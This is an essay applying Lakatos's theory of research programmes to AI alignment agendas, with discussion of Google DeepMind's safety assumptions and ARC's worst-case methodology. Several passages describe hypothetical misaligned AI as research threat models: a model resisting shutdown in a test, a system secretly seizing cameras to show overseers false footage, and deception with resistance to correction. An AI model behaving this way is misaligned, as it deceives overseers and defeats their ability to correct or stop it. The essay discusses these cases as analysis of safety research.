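# When alignment research agendas should treat their core assumptions as non-negotiable

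## What a protected core assumption is

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence systems do what the people responsible for them intend, and on keeping the systems safe when they don't. Most of this work belongs to a research agenda, which is a sustained line of work by people who share premises and methods. Interpretability researchers, for example, try to work out what a neural network is computing from its internal activity, and they take for granted that this activity has a structure people can learn to read. Researchers on scalable oversight look for ways to supervise work that is too long or difficult for a person to check unaided, and they usually assume that judging an answer is easier than producing one. Corrigibility researchers study a system's disposition to accept correction, modification and shutdown by the people responsible for it. They assume that developers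 can train this disposition into a system and that it will last.

A research agenda depends on its core assumptions in a way that it doesn't depend on the hypotheses a team tests week by week. Researchers who stopped believing that a network's internals are readable, for example, would no longer have an interpretability agenda. So people tend to protect these assumptions, and when an experiment goes badly they look for the mistake elsewhere. This is often sensible, because almost every new line of work fails a good deal at first, but it can also lead able people to spend ten years on something that was never going to work.

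Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), a Hungarian-born philosopher at the London School of Economics, supplied much of the vocabulary for telling these situations apart. He wrote about mathematics, physics and chemistry but never about alignment, so applying his ideas to it is always an analogy. Other fields often borrow from him too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) counts thirty-three papers that cited him in the first twenty-five days of 2015. At most ten were straight philosophy, and the rest were on subjects such as international relations and clinical psychology. The analogy with alignment is limited because Lakatos had factual claims about the world in mind, while some premises in alignment are requirements, meaning conditions that a system must meet, such as that people can always switch it off. Evidence can show that a requirement is unattainable or that meeting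 it would sacrifice too much, but it cannot show that the requirement is false.

### Duhem's problem

The difficulty begins with a point of logic that philosophers associate with the French physicist Pierre Duhem. A general theory seldom predicts any observation by itself. Newton's three laws of motion and his law of gravitation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, do not tell an astronomer what will appear in tonight's sky. For that the astronomer must add the positions, masses and velocities of the heavenly bodies, the Earth included. Philosophers call these additions auxiliary hypotheses. Write C for the core theory, A for the auxiliaries and O for the predicted observation. A failed prediction then supports this inference:

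1. If C and A are both true, then O.
2. Not O.
3. Therefore C and A are not both true.

The inference is a valid modus tollens, but line 3 means only that C is false, A is false, or both are, and lines 1 and 2 don't determine which. In practice A consists of several auxiliary assumptions, A₁ to Aₙ, so the inference shows only that at least one of n + 1 statements is false. A scientist who concludes that C is false is also assuming that all the auxiliaries are true, and needs separate grounds for that assumption.

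A hypothetical case in alignment has the same structure. Suppose a team holds that its training method makes a model corrigible in general, including in situations unlike those in training (C). The team predicts that the model will let an operator shut it down halfway through an unfamiliar task (O). This prediction also assumes that the training run finished properly, that the model treated the test as a real situation rather than a puzzle to win, and that the scoring software can tell resistance from compliance. If the software then reports that the model resisted, the team knows that at least one of these four assumptions is false, but not which.

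Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, imagined astronomers who test a theory of gravitation on satellites orbiting a distant radio star. The radio telescope at Jodrell Bank gives them coordinates that contradict the theory. But those coordinates depend on the theory of radio-optics behind the telescope, so the astronomers could equally conclude that radio-optics is wrong. On Lakatos's view, the experiment establishes an inconsistency between theories, and the scientists decide which of them to treat as the one under test. Interpreting a score on an alignment benchmark likewise requires assumptions about what the benchmark measures.

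One auxiliary assumption that people rarely write down is that nothing else is interfering. Philosophers call it the ceteris paribus clause, Latin for "other things being equal". A planet's path follows from Newton's laws only if no unknown body is pulling on it, and nobody can search the whole universe to make sure. Scientists can test the clause by naming possible disturbances and looking for each, but they can never rule out all of them.

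### Hard core and protective belt

If logic does not settle which assumption to blame for a failed prediction, scientists need a policy for deciding. Lakatos thought successful sciences already had one, and he set out to describe it and say when it is rational.

He appraised research programmes rather than single theories. A research programme is a series of theories that share a hard core, the assumptions that members agree not to give up when a prediction fails. In Newton's programme, the hard core consists of the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. When a prediction fails, members instead change the protective belt of auxiliary assumptions around the core, such as the starting positions of the planets and the theories behind the instruments. The negative heuristic is the rule against blaming failures on the hard core. In the notation above, a member who reaches line 3 keeps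 C and revises A.

Lakatos stated explicitly that the core is protected by a decision. Observations could contradict Newton's laws, but Newtonians chose not to let any observation count against them. Lakatos disagreed with earlier philosophers who thought that only vague or untestable "metaphysical" claims could play this role. This matters for anyone assessing an alignment agenda, because a premise can be testable and still go untested for years if everyone in the field has agreed to test other things instead.

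Besides protecting its core, a programme has a positive heuristic, a plan for which problems to tackle next and how to change the protective belt. Lakatos illustrated it with his reconstruction of how Newton worked. Newton began with a single point-like planet moving round a fixed, point-like sun. His own third law ruled that model out, so he let both bodies revolve round their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets, ignoring the forces between them. Next he replaced the points with solid balls. According to Lakatos, the mathematics of this step delayed publication of the *Principia* by more than a decade. Newton then let the balls spin, added forces between the planets and finally allowed for planets that bulge.

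Hardly any of these changes were made because a prediction had failed. Newton must have known that his first models were false, and he knew roughly what would replace them, so a refutation of the point-planet model would have taught him nothing. Early failures of a deliberately simplified model therefore carry little weight against the core, provided that the researchers could have described their plan for the next model before the failure.

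### The imaginary planet

Lakatos's best-known illustration is a story from his lectures, which he printed in the 1968 paper and, at greater length, in his chapter of Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970). In it, a physicist working before Einstein uses Newton's laws and the accepted initial conditions to calculate the path of a newly discovered planet, p. The planet strays from that path.

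The physicist keeps Newton's theory and proposes that an unknown planet, p′, is pulling p off course. He works out its mass and orbit. Existing telescopes are too weak to show so small a body, so an astronomer applies for a grant to build a bigger one. Three years later the telescope is ready, but the astronomer does not find p′.

The physicist keeps both Newton's theory and p′. He suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding the planet. He calculates the cloud's location and properties, and asks for money to send up a satellite. The satellite's instruments record no cloud.

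Next, he suspects the instruments. In the 1968 version, he questions the theory on which they work. In the 1970 version, he supposes that a magnetic field in that region disturbed them, and a second satellite goes up to look for the field but finds nothing either. Either someone then proposes another hypothesis or the whole affair disappears into "the dusty volumes of periodicals".

Lakatos saw gains in testable content where many readers will see a man making excuses. His case depends on measuring content as his older colleague Karl Popper did, by how many observable states of affairs a theory rules out. Before the trouble with p, the physicist's theory implied nothing in particular about some empty-looking patch of sky. Once he has posited p′, the theory rules out a sufficiently strong telescope finding that patch empty at the calculated time. With the dust cloud added, it also rules out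 a satellite recording clean space in a certain region. The magnetic field rules out a third result, which a different instrument can check. Each step gives the physicist a new way to be wrong, and if any of the searches had succeeded, he would have discovered something that nobody was looking for.

An easier repair is to say that Newton's laws hold for every body except p. This also removes the contradiction, but the amended theory forbids less than the old one did and gives astronomers nothing new to look for. Lakatos called such changes content-decreasing and thought them unscientific. He was fairly relaxed about scientists who list an anomaly as unexplained and carry on with other work, but he objected to treating the exemption as an explanation.

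Astronomers twice made the physicist's first move, with opposite results. William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, and its orbit did not fit Newtonian calculations. According to Science News' *Trust in gravity isn't always the best astronomy policy*, Alexis Bouvard's analysis of the orbit, published in 1821, left out all the sightings made before Herschel's discovery because they did not match the mathematics. Discarding data that conflict with a theory protects the theory but gives no one a new place to look. Urbain Le Verrier instead attributed the discrepancy to an unseen body, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846, as CNRS News recounts.

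Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from predictions, and Le Verrier again posited an unseen planet, this time inside Mercury's orbit, which astronomers called Vulcan. *Hypothetical Planets*, a history on the astronomy site of the Brazilian university UFRGS, describes how two observers reported small discs near the sun that matched neither each other nor the earlier claims, and how searches at several total eclipses then found nothing. In 1916 Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for Mercury's motion without an extra planet, which showed that the fault lay in the core assumption, Newton's theory of gravity.

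The Neptune and Vulcan hypotheses relied on very similar reasoning. Each defended Newton's laws by positing an unseen planet and predicting where astronomers could find it. The quality of the defence therefore did not show whether the core assumption was true, but it did ensure that someone would look for the planet.

### Progress and degeneration

Lakatos turned this into a standard for whole programmes. He considered a series of theories in which scientists make each one from the last by changing the belt to deal with some anomaly, while keeping whatever the last one got right. The series is theoretically progressive if every new theory predicts some fact that its predecessor did not, and empirically progressive if observation confirms some of those new predictions. A programme is progressive if it is both. Otherwise it is degenerating, because its changes predict nothing new or its new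 predictions keep failing.

In these definitions, a fact counts as new only if it was improbable, or even impossible, given what people knew before. Someone who has seen one white swan and predicts another has made no progress by Lakatos's standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that novelty depends partly on comparison with rivals, so a programme gains no credit for a prediction that its competitors or conventional wisdom would have made anyway. Edmond Halley's forecast of when and where a comet would reappear meets the standard because no rival of Newton's theory could have produced it with that precision.

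Lakatos's example of a degenerating programme was Marxism. Its bold early predictions included that the working class would grow absolutely poorer and that the first socialist revolution would break out in the most industrially developed society. These predictions failed, and Lakatos thought Marxists explained each failure with hypotheses that were made up after the event and yielded no successful predictions of their own. He had been a Stalinist official in Hungary before he became a critic, so he was not a neutral judge, but the pattern he described does not depend on whether he was fair to Marxism.

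By these definitions, the planet story is less of a success than Lakatos claimed. In the 1968 version, he left open whether any of the searches succeeds, and described the series as consistently progressive in theory and "intermittently" so in observation. In the 1970 version, published in Lakatos and Musgrave, the physicist finds no planet, no cloud and no field. Yet some thirty pages later in the same chapter, Lakatos contradicts this by writing that each prediction in the story is "in the end verified". If the searches all fail, the series is theoretically but not empirically progressive, which makes it degenerating by the formal definition. The story does support a more modest conclusion, that a scientist who keeps a theory through several failed predictions by changing auxiliary assumptions is not necessarily cheating. It gives no reason to think that he should keep doing so as the failures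 accumulate.

The rule Lakatos settled on was looser than the formal definition. Every change to the protective belt must add testable content, but the new predictions need to be confirmed only now and then. He said he made the rule loose deliberately, to leave rational scope for what he called dogmatic adherence to a programme in the face of apparent refutations. The stricter requirement, that changes add testable content, is also easier to apply, because one can check by analysis at once whether a change adds predictions, but it may take indefinitely long to find out whether they come true.

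The hypothetical shutdown test shows how the strict half would work in alignment. The team could explain the model's resistance by saying that it recognized the set-up as artificial and treated it as a game. This reply protects the core assumption and also predicts that the resistance will disappear in a test the model cannot distinguish from ordinary use, which someone can run next month. The same team could also reply, just as sincerely, that a model which resists was never "truly" corrigible, so the training method has not failed but merely has yet to be applied successfully. This reply also protects the core assumption, but it gives no one a new test to run.

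### Popper and Kuhn on commitment

Lakatos developed his scheme during a dispute. On one side, Popper held that science consists of bold guesses and determined attempts to refute them, and that intellectual honesty means saying in advance what would make one give up a position. "Criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand", he wrote, and he asked psychoanalysts what clinical responses would persuade them that psychoanalysis itself, and not just a particular diagnosis, was mistaken. This demand has an obvious appeal for anyone who funds research, because people who have named their conditions beforehand find it harder to explain away a bad result.

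Lakatos put Popper's question to the Newtonians by asking what observation would make them abandon Newtonian theory itself, and not just some version of it. He used the planet story to answer that no single observation would. If failing to name a refuting observation disqualifies Freud, it also disqualifies the most successful science of its age. This is a good argument against requiring that a single experiment could refute a hard core. But most of Popper's demand still stands, because Lakatos insisted that every auxiliary hypothesis added to save the core should come with a test it could fail.

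The historian of science Thomas Kuhn disagreed. In his chapter of Lakatos and Musgrave's collection, he argued that Popper had mistaken rare revolutions for the whole of science. Most research, he said, is "normal science", in which a researcher takes the current theory for granted and tries to solve a puzzle within it, such as which component of their diet is making laboratory rats fat. If the attempt fails, colleagues conclude that the researcher was not clever enough rather than that the theory is wrong. Kuhn even claimed that a field becomes a science when its members stop arguing about fundamentals. Philosophers have argued about them since the Greeks, which on his account is one reason philosophy is not a science.

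Kuhn held that normal science shows both where a theory needs testing and how to test it, since only people who have worked the theory out in fine detail will notice where it fails. When gross failures accumulate, or the ablest people in a field repeatedly fail to solve the same puzzle, the profession may begin to blame the theory, and a crisis follows. Samuel Schindler (2024), in *Normal science*, rejects the common reading of Kuhn's normal scientist as uncritical or dogmatic.

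Popper replied to Kuhn that the normal scientist is a person "one ought to be sorry for", badly taught and a victim of indoctrination, and he thought the spread of such people a danger to science and even to civilisation. But in the same reply he conceded a good part of Kuhn's point, writing that he had "always stressed the need for some dogmatism" because scientists who give in to criticism too easily will never find out where the real power of their theories lies. He had made much the same remark in a 1940 footnote, allowing that nobody would discover what is in a theory unless some people stuck to it as long as they could. Lakatos called such remarks a reluctant admission of an "undigested anomaly" in Popper's own research programme.

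The concession only narrows the dispute. Popper accepted stubbornness as a way to get the most out of a theory before judging it, but he didn't accept one dogma ruling a whole field for long periods. Kuhn thought such periods produced most knowledge. Rowbottom's *Kuhn vs. Popper on Criticism and Dogmatism in Science* suggests that part of the disagreement may rest on the assumption that every scientist should behave alike. A group can include both people who defend a theory and people who attack it.

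Lakatos accepted Kuhn's view that researchers hold on to their core assumptions stubbornly, but he added a condition in the spirit of Popper. He complained that Kuhn had reduced the abandonment of a commitment to crowd psychology, a "contagious panic" in the profession. That is a little unfair, since Kuhn did tie crises to repeated failure at puzzles with agreed standards of solution, but Kuhn gave outsiders no way to tell a justified loss of confidence from a change of mood. Lakatos looked instead at the record of the belt, the assumptions around the core that researchers are free to change. Researchers may protect the core as long as these changes keep leading to predictions of new facts and some of the predictions come true. Once the programme stops producing new predictions, the core "might have to be abandoned". Lakatos chose the word "might" with some care, and critics have complained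 ever since that he never said how long a programme can go without new predictions before researchers should give up its core.

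## Writing down what an agenda assumes

A research lead who is considering giving up an agenda's hard core first needs to know which assumptions are in it. Lakatos reconstructed Newton's hard core centuries later, when everyone knew how the programme had turned out. Researchers working on a current agenda don't have that hindsight. They picked up its assumptions when they joined, and some of these have never appeared in a paper or grant proposal because none of their colleagues would have disagreed with them.

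### Two tests for the core

One way to find an agenda's core is to imagine removing a premise and ask whether what remains is still the same agenda. By this test, the core of interpretability includes the assumption that a network's internals can be read. A team's favourite tool for reading them is part of the protective belt, since a team that lost it would look for another.

The other test is to see which assumptions people revise when results disappoint and which they leave alone. Records are better evidence than interviews here, since most researchers sincerely believe they would change their minds about anything. A lead could list the last half-dozen disappointing results and note what the team changed after each. Neither test is Lakatos's own, but both follow from his definitions, because the core is what the theories in a programme share and the negative heuristic is a rule about which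 assumptions to blame.

The two tests usually agree, and when they don't, the reason is worth finding. Sometimes people call a premise essential but quietly drop it after a few months of poor results, which shows it was never core. The opposite case is more dangerous. An assumption may be inessential and still escape blame for decades because nobody has noticed it. Lakatos described an example from chemistry. In 1815 William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Many measured weights were not, so his followers blamed impure samples and worked for generations on purifying them. They took for granted that chemical methods can separate any two pure elements. After 1910, Ernest Rutherford's school worked out that this was false, because two forms of an element can behave identically in chemical reactions and still differ in weight. If anyone had written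 down the assumption about separation, Prout's followers could have dropped it without giving up anything they cared about.

Research leads can find an example of a written-out core in neuroscience. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (Doerig, Sommers and colleagues, 2022) describes work that uses artificial neural networks to study the brain, and states the core of that work in two sentences. Roughly, the core is that the best way to understand how brains compute and learn is to model them with networks, which researchers define by their architecture, input data, objective and learning rule. More specific claims, such as that one type of image-recognition network is a good model of human vision, belong to the belt, and researchers can give them up without abandoning the programme. Critics point out that small, deliberate changes to an image can fool a network but not a person, and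 conclude that networks are bad models of vision. Doerig and colleagues conclude instead that present networks lack some mechanism that people have and that later networks will need.

Once the core is written down, an outsider can at least see that this reply is a choice, and how little the core rules out. "Best" is a comparison with other approaches, so no experiment on a single network could test it. Doerig and colleagues also set a loose boundary. They exclude attempts to copy every biological detail of a brain, and models that a few equations can express, but admit most network models that someone could use to test a hypothesis about the brain.

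### Four kinds of premise

A list of premises is of little use unless it notes what could count against each one. That depends on the kind of premise, and alignment agendas mix at least four kinds.

Some premises are factual claims about how the world is or will be, such as the claim that AI capabilities will not jump without warning. Observations can count against these premises, though Duhem's problem still applies.

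Others are working assumptions, which people adopt to make a problem tractable whether or not they believe them. Newton, for example, treated planets as points. More recently, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) analyses simple neural networks whose connection weights are random. It would be a valid objection that the results stop holding once the weights are no longer random, or that nobody has a plan for getting from this simple case to the networks people use. Pointing out that training sets the weights of those networks doesn't count against the work, because the researchers already know it.

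A requirement can be impossible to meet or not worth meeting, but it can't be false. If a model resists shutdown, it violates the requirement that it accept shutdown but doesn't refute that requirement. Scientist AI, a proposal for systems that explain the world without pursuing goals in it, requires those systems to be non-autonomous, and many corrigibility proposals likewise require human control.

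Moral claims concern what people ought to do or value. An experiment cannot refute one directly, but it can refute a factual claim that supports it. For example, someone might believe that people should make the final decisions because they understand their own interests better than any machine does, and that reason could stop being true. When no such factual claim is in dispute, the usual objection is that the moral claim conflicts with other moral judgements that its holders are less willing to give up.

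The sorting is rarely clean, since one sentence can express premises of different kinds. "AI stays under human control" can express all four.

| Kind of premise | What the sentence then means | What could count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Factual claim | People will in fact be able to correct and stop AI systems. | Systems that evade correction, or good evidence that methods of control will stop working |
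| Working assumption | Suppose that operators can always stop the system, and study some other problem. | Results that become useless once the operators' power is in doubt |
| Requirement | Nobody may deploy a system that people cannot correct and stop. | A demonstration that no useful system can meet the condition, or that meeting it costs too much |
| Moral claim | People ought to have the final say over AI systems. | An argument that someone else has a better claim, or that their having the final say would do great harm |

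Arguments go wrong when the sentence changes its meaning halfway through. Consider this one:

1. AI systems must stay under human control.
2. If a system is under human control, its operators can stop it when it misbehaves.
3. Therefore, the operators can stop the system when it misbehaves.

Many people would accept line 1 as a requirement. But line 3 is a prediction, and it follows only if line 1 is a factual claim that systems will stay under control. A team that doesn't notice it has switched from the requirement to the factual claim may leave out the precautions it would need if the operators could not stop the system. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano estimated a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. His estimate is a reason to keep those precautions rather than rely on the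 factual claim, but it doesn't weaken the requirement and may even be a reason to enforce it more strictly.

People also make the opposite mistake. Someone who says "Control won't last, so there's no point in demanding it" is treating a pessimistic forecast as proof of impossibility. A third mistake is to confuse a requirement with a moral claim. The argument that people have no right to command a conscious machine forever may be a good objection to a moral claim about permanent control, but it doesn't follow that this year's models should lack an off switch.

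Lakatos observed that scientists can restate a rule of method as a claim about the world. For example, the rule against saving a theory by exempting awkward cases becomes "Nature does not allow exceptions". In a passage that Lakatos quoted in a footnote, the philosopher John Watkins warned that there is a logical gap between the two, because a person may reject the claim as a statement of fact and still follow it as a rule. A physicist might suspect that nature does allow exceptions, yet refuse on principle to accept one as an explanation.

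In the same way, a researcher can doubt that people will keep control of AI and still insist that every system be built to keep people in control. This position is consistent and probably common in alignment research. But a researcher who holds it is not justified in assuming that people will keep control.

### Google DeepMind's assumptions

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's research agenda for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that rivals skilled people across a wide range of tasks. They state five core assumptions, all factual claims, and for each they give the evidence and the implications for their research. They discuss what would follow if the assumption failed fully for only one of the five and partly for another. For the other three, the reader has to work this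 out from the role the assumption plays in the agenda.

The broadest assumption Shah and colleagues make is that developers will keep building frontier AI within the current paradigm, which relies on more computation and data, learning and search to turn these into capabilities, and more efficient algorithms. Computation in the largest training runs had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. One analysis they cite found that supplies of power, chips and data could plausibly support a run in 2030 with 10,000 times the computation of GPT-4, and they knew of no mature rival approach. The assumption also gets some support from Christiano, who wrote in 2026 that his 2016 guess at what transformative AI would look like was a good description of the present.

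Shah and colleagues name two ways this assumption could fail. If progress stalls, much of their research would lose its relevance, but so would most of the danger, and they say the agenda would fail "relatively gracefully". If a new paradigm replaces the current one, many of their plans would no longer apply and they would have to "fundamentally reconsider" the approach. Naming these conditions is similar to Popper's request that people state in advance what would make them give up a theory.

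Shah and colleagues also assume that AI progress will not stop at human level. The best chess program had a rating of 3643 in 2024, while the highest any human has reached is 2882, which gives the program an expected score of nearly 99%. Programs had also surpassed people at Go and at predicting the structure of proteins, and AI systems were becoming more general. Shah and colleagues call this evidence "somewhat anecdotal", but they found no principled reason why progress should stop at the level of the ablest people. The assumption leads them to use AI systems to help supervise other AI systems, since people alone could not keep up. If it is false, developers will have wasted effort on more elaborate supervision than they needed, but that isn't dangerous. Some of that effort might still be useful, because AI with merely human abilities could produce more work than people could supervise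 if developers ran it at enormous scale and speed.

Shah and colleagues assume that nobody knows when highly capable AI will arrive and that it could plausibly come by 2030. As evidence, they cite how widely forecasts vary and how quickly they change. In a 2022 survey, AI researchers' combined forecast gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. A year later the date was 2047. Shah and colleagues therefore concentrate on "anytime" measures, which developers could quickly add to present systems. If AI takes several decades, their agenda will have left out slower, more fundamental research that there was time for, such as applying formal methods to AI.

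Next, they assume that AI could plausibly speed up its own development. They use a simple growth model. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, λ the rate at which extra research effort pays off, and β the rate at which further improvements get harder to find. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, c, the model gives

dA/dt = θ · c^λ · A^(1 + λ − β),

where θ is a constant. When λ is greater than β, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last, even without new hardware. So the important quantity is the ratio r = λ/β, and whether it exceeds 1. A study they cite estimated r at 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15. For the other fields it examined, the median estimates were above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. The model also ignores the time and computation that experiments take, which makes it too optimistic about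 growth. This is thin support for a forecast, but Shah and colleagues only claim that acceleration is plausible. If it doesn't happen, safety researchers will have more time than they planned for.

Approximate continuity is the assumption whose failure would be most dangerous. It holds that general capabilities will not make large, sudden jumps relative to the computation, data and research effort that go into them. This lets Google DeepMind test its methods on each generation of models and prepare only for the next few. Shah and colleagues can tolerate surprises that are rare, confined to narrow abilities, and do not take a model from incapable to reliable in a single step. They say that protecting against every possible jump beyond those limits would be economically infeasible. If one step led from a chatbot to a system that could replace all human labour, they think they would very likely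 have overlooked some major problem.

Their evidence is fairly good for broad measures of ability. Historical searches have found few large discontinuities in technologies that people were working hard to improve. One study predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within a percentage point, using a twentieth of that model's computation. Progress on individual tasks is less regular. Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% accuracy in one jump, and most of those they describe involved at least a roughly tenfold increase in computation. Some researchers argue that such jumps are artefacts of all-or-nothing scoring and disappear under a smoother measure. Shah and colleagues are rightly wary of this argument, because people tend to identify the smoother measure only after they have seen the jump.

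Because the assumption concerns inputs and not calendar time, it could hold even if progress became very fast. If AI systems took over AI research, capabilities might rise sharply within a short period, but research effort would have risen sharply too, so continuity would technically hold. Safety researchers could cope only if AI accelerated their own work about as much as it accelerated everything else. Shah and colleagues expect roughly equal acceleration in the foreseeable future and say that the longer run is hard to predict. The agenda plainly depends on that expectation but doesn't list it among the five core assumptions.

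Elsewhere they mention premises that the list omits. Their defence against misuse assumes that dangerous capabilities arise in large models from centralised developers. If such capabilities came from combining parts that anyone could reproduce, a criminal could rebuild a part without its safeguards. They also set aside the risk that a system's goals drift while people are using it, because they judged that models could not yet learn enough during use for this to happen. They rightly add that developers should keep monitoring this ability.

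The most interesting omission is the premise that the benefits of AGI outweigh its risks, given suitable precautions. Shah and colleagues argue for it at length at the end of the chapter on assumptions, and add that anyone who would forgo the benefits needs significant evidence. The premise is partly factual, since it depends on what AGI could do for schools and medicine, but it also depends on moral questions about how to weigh those gains against a small chance of catastrophe and who should bear the burden of proof. Shah and colleagues remark that safety is easy if it is the only goal, since nobody has to build AGI at all. Without the premise about benefits, not building AGI would be a serious option and theirs would be a different agenda. By the first test, this premise is therefore a stronger candidate for a core assumption than the one about timing.

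### Christiano's worst-case standard

Google DeepMind's agenda depends on facts about how AI will develop. In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) tried to depend on as few such facts as possible. He wanted to avoid "egregious misalignment", in which an AI system strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Most proposed remedies work only if neural networks learn and generalise in convenient ways. Christiano looked for a training method that would work however networks learn and generalise.

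He proposes a method and then tries to tell a plausible story in which it fails. One such story is enough to rule the method out, even if the failure is unlikely. A method also fails if it is uncompetitive, meaning that developers who used it would fall behind those who didn't.

He gives three examples. In the simplest, people watch predicted videos of what would happen under various plans, and the AI system chooses the plan they would rate highest. Because the system may understand the world better than they do, it could find a plan to secretly take control of the cameras and show them false but pleasing footage. Human feedback alone therefore fails the standard.

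The obvious fix is to give the human judges AI assistants that point out what they have missed. Christiano's story of how this could fail supposes that the system has learned a very complicated model of the world, including events that no camera shows, such as what code a distant computer is running. If nobody can break that learning into pieces small enough for the assistants to check, the assistants cannot tell the judges whether the unseen events are sinister. Developers who refuse to use the model at all will lose to those who do.

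A further repair, imitative generalisation, searches only for models of the world that people can understand with help. Christiano imagined a system that predicts everything by simulating atoms and never represents the larger things people care about. This story contradicted itself, because a computer cannot run a detailed simulation of a world that includes that same computer. He then replaced the atoms with a simpler but alien description of the world, and the problem returned. The standard excludes incoherent stories, but a failed story is easy to repair.

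The standard combines a requirement with a factual claim. It requires a method to survive every plausible story, which is a constraint on research methods and not on AI systems. It also assumes that some method can do this, and Christiano put the odds of that at only 25–50%. As in the position Watkins described, he was following a prescription without believing the corresponding fact. This made sense because he expected failure to be informative too. If no method survived, he hoped to learn which simple situations make misalignment so hard to avoid. If every method looked doomed, he might add an explicit assumption about the world and discard the stories that violated it, so the agenda would keep a record of its core as the core grew.

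The method rules out techniques that might work well in practice, and researchers who use it spend time on failures that may never occur. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work would matter, so he wanted theoretical and empirical work to proceed in parallel.

The rule also depends on what counts as "plausible". Rohin Shah, later the lead author of Google DeepMind's agenda, asked in the comments how one knows when a failure story is compelling enough to abandon a method. He recalled that around 2016 people had raised serious objections to iterated amplification, one of Christiano's favoured approaches. Christiano replied that he treats a story as plausible until someone proves otherwise, which is a low bar. But he added that he had probably always had a story about how iterated amplification might fail, and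 that until mid-2017 he had still thought something like it could work without too many big changes. By the test of blame, he responded to the early stories by planning repairs rather than dropping the approach, which is normal in a Lakatosian programme but looser than the written rule.

ARC's early report on eliciting latent knowledge was about how to get a system to reveal what it knows, for example that someone has tampered with the cameras. According to *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, the organisation no longer pursues most of the approaches in that report. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a more concrete target. The usual way to learn how a network behaves is to run it on many random inputs and average the results. ARC wants to do better by analysing the network's internal workings, and it has stated the belief behind this aim as a semi-formal "matching sampling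 principle".

Wu and colleagues, all at ARC, then reached the target in a simple case. For a network of width n (roughly the number of units in each layer) and an acceptable error of size ε, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². For small enough errors, their method takes time proportional to n/ε², so its speed advantage grows with n. It passes a compact statistical description of the inputs through the network, layer by layer, without sampling. In experiments on networks of width 256 with four hidden layers, it beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of computing budget, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was larger for rarer events, which matters for safety because the worst failures may be too rare for sampling to find.

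This may no longer be worst-case research. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in a survey of the field, classes the agenda as worst-case. Christiano's 2026 post supports this reading, since ARC conjectures that, for all problems, its kind of estimate improves faster with computation than the best empirical method. But Wu and colleagues proved an average-case result about random weights, so "worst-case" now describes ARC's goal better than what it has proved.

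The written core has also changed. A later overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, warns that earlier public accounts leave out much of what is now central, which is a good reason to date any list of premises. In 2026 Christiano reduced the plan to two factual bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks very likely. The second is that finding such explanations for neural networks is tractable, which he gives less than even odds. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, raises objections to the assumption that explanations can be found. He also offers a reason for hope, since similar objections would have suggested that ordinary training could never work, and it does.

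Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. He also says that if the agenda fails, ARC has a significant probability of finding out within 6 to 12 months. The 2021 standard had no such timeline, because a researcher whose methods have all failed can always try to think of another.

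## When evidence allows a factual assumption to be protected

When an interpretability tool fails, its makers can blame the tool and keep assuming that networks are readable. This is logically consistent, and Lakatos made it a rule. But if the premise is a factual claim, enough failures should make it hard to believe. How many it takes depends partly on how well supported the premise was beforehand and partly on what rival theories would have predicted. Philosophers have quantified both, often using a case from nineteenth-century chemistry.

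### Prout's whole numbers

Prout claimed that atomic weights are whole numbers because he thought hydrogen was the building block of the other elements. On the scale where hydrogen weighs 1, chlorine should have weighed 36, but chemists measured 35.83. According to *The Duhem Problem* (2018), Prout and his ally Thomas Thomson attributed such gaps to experimental error and proposed adjusting the figures to fit the theory.

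Blaming error was reasonable at first, because techniques were crude and many elements do weigh very nearly a whole number. But if error was to blame, the gaps should have closed as methods improved. The Belgian chemist Jean Servais Stas made far more careful measurements, and the gaps remained. Chlorine's measured weight moved away from a whole number, and the modern figure is about 35.45, nearly halfway between two whole numbers. By the middle of the century, Stas had concluded that Prout's law was an illusion.

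The gaps came from isotopes, the chemically inseparable forms of an element that Rutherford's school later recognised. About three-quarters of chlorine atoms weigh close to 35 and the rest close to 37, so an ordinary sample averages about 35.5 however carefully a chemist purifies it. Stas had measured the average well, but Prout had been roughly right about the individual atoms. Lakatos cited the fall and revival of Prout's theory as evidence that scientists should not discard a theory merely because it has been refuted, since later work may overturn the refutation.

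Prout's followers were lucky, though. Their core assumption was nearly right, but better samples and technique would never have reconciled it with the measured atomic weights. That required an understanding of isotopes, which nobody could have had in 1860. Whether it was reasonable to keep the assumption depends on what a chemist of the time should have believed.

### One failed prediction

Bayes's theorem is a rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. With C for the core and A for the auxiliary assumptions, as before, and E for the awkward result,

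P(C | E) = P(E | C) × P(C) / P(E).

P(C) is the prior, the probability of the core before anyone takes the result into account. P(C | E) is the posterior, its probability afterwards. P(E | C) is the likelihood, the probability of the result if the core is true. Subjective Bayesians treat all three as one person's degrees of belief.

The philosopher Jon Dorling applied the theorem to Duhem's problem in 1979, and Colin Howson and Peter Urbach later used his approach on Prout. Here C is Prout's hypothesis, A is the assumption that the measurements were good enough to give an exact figure, and E is the figure of 35.83. Howson and Urbach supposed that a chemist of Prout's day would have given C a prior of 0.9 and A a prior of 0.6. The following likelihoods reproduce their results:

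- If C and A are both true, the probability of E is 0, because an accurate measurement would have given 36.
- If C is true and A is false, it is 0.02.
- If C is false, it is 0.01, whether or not A is true.

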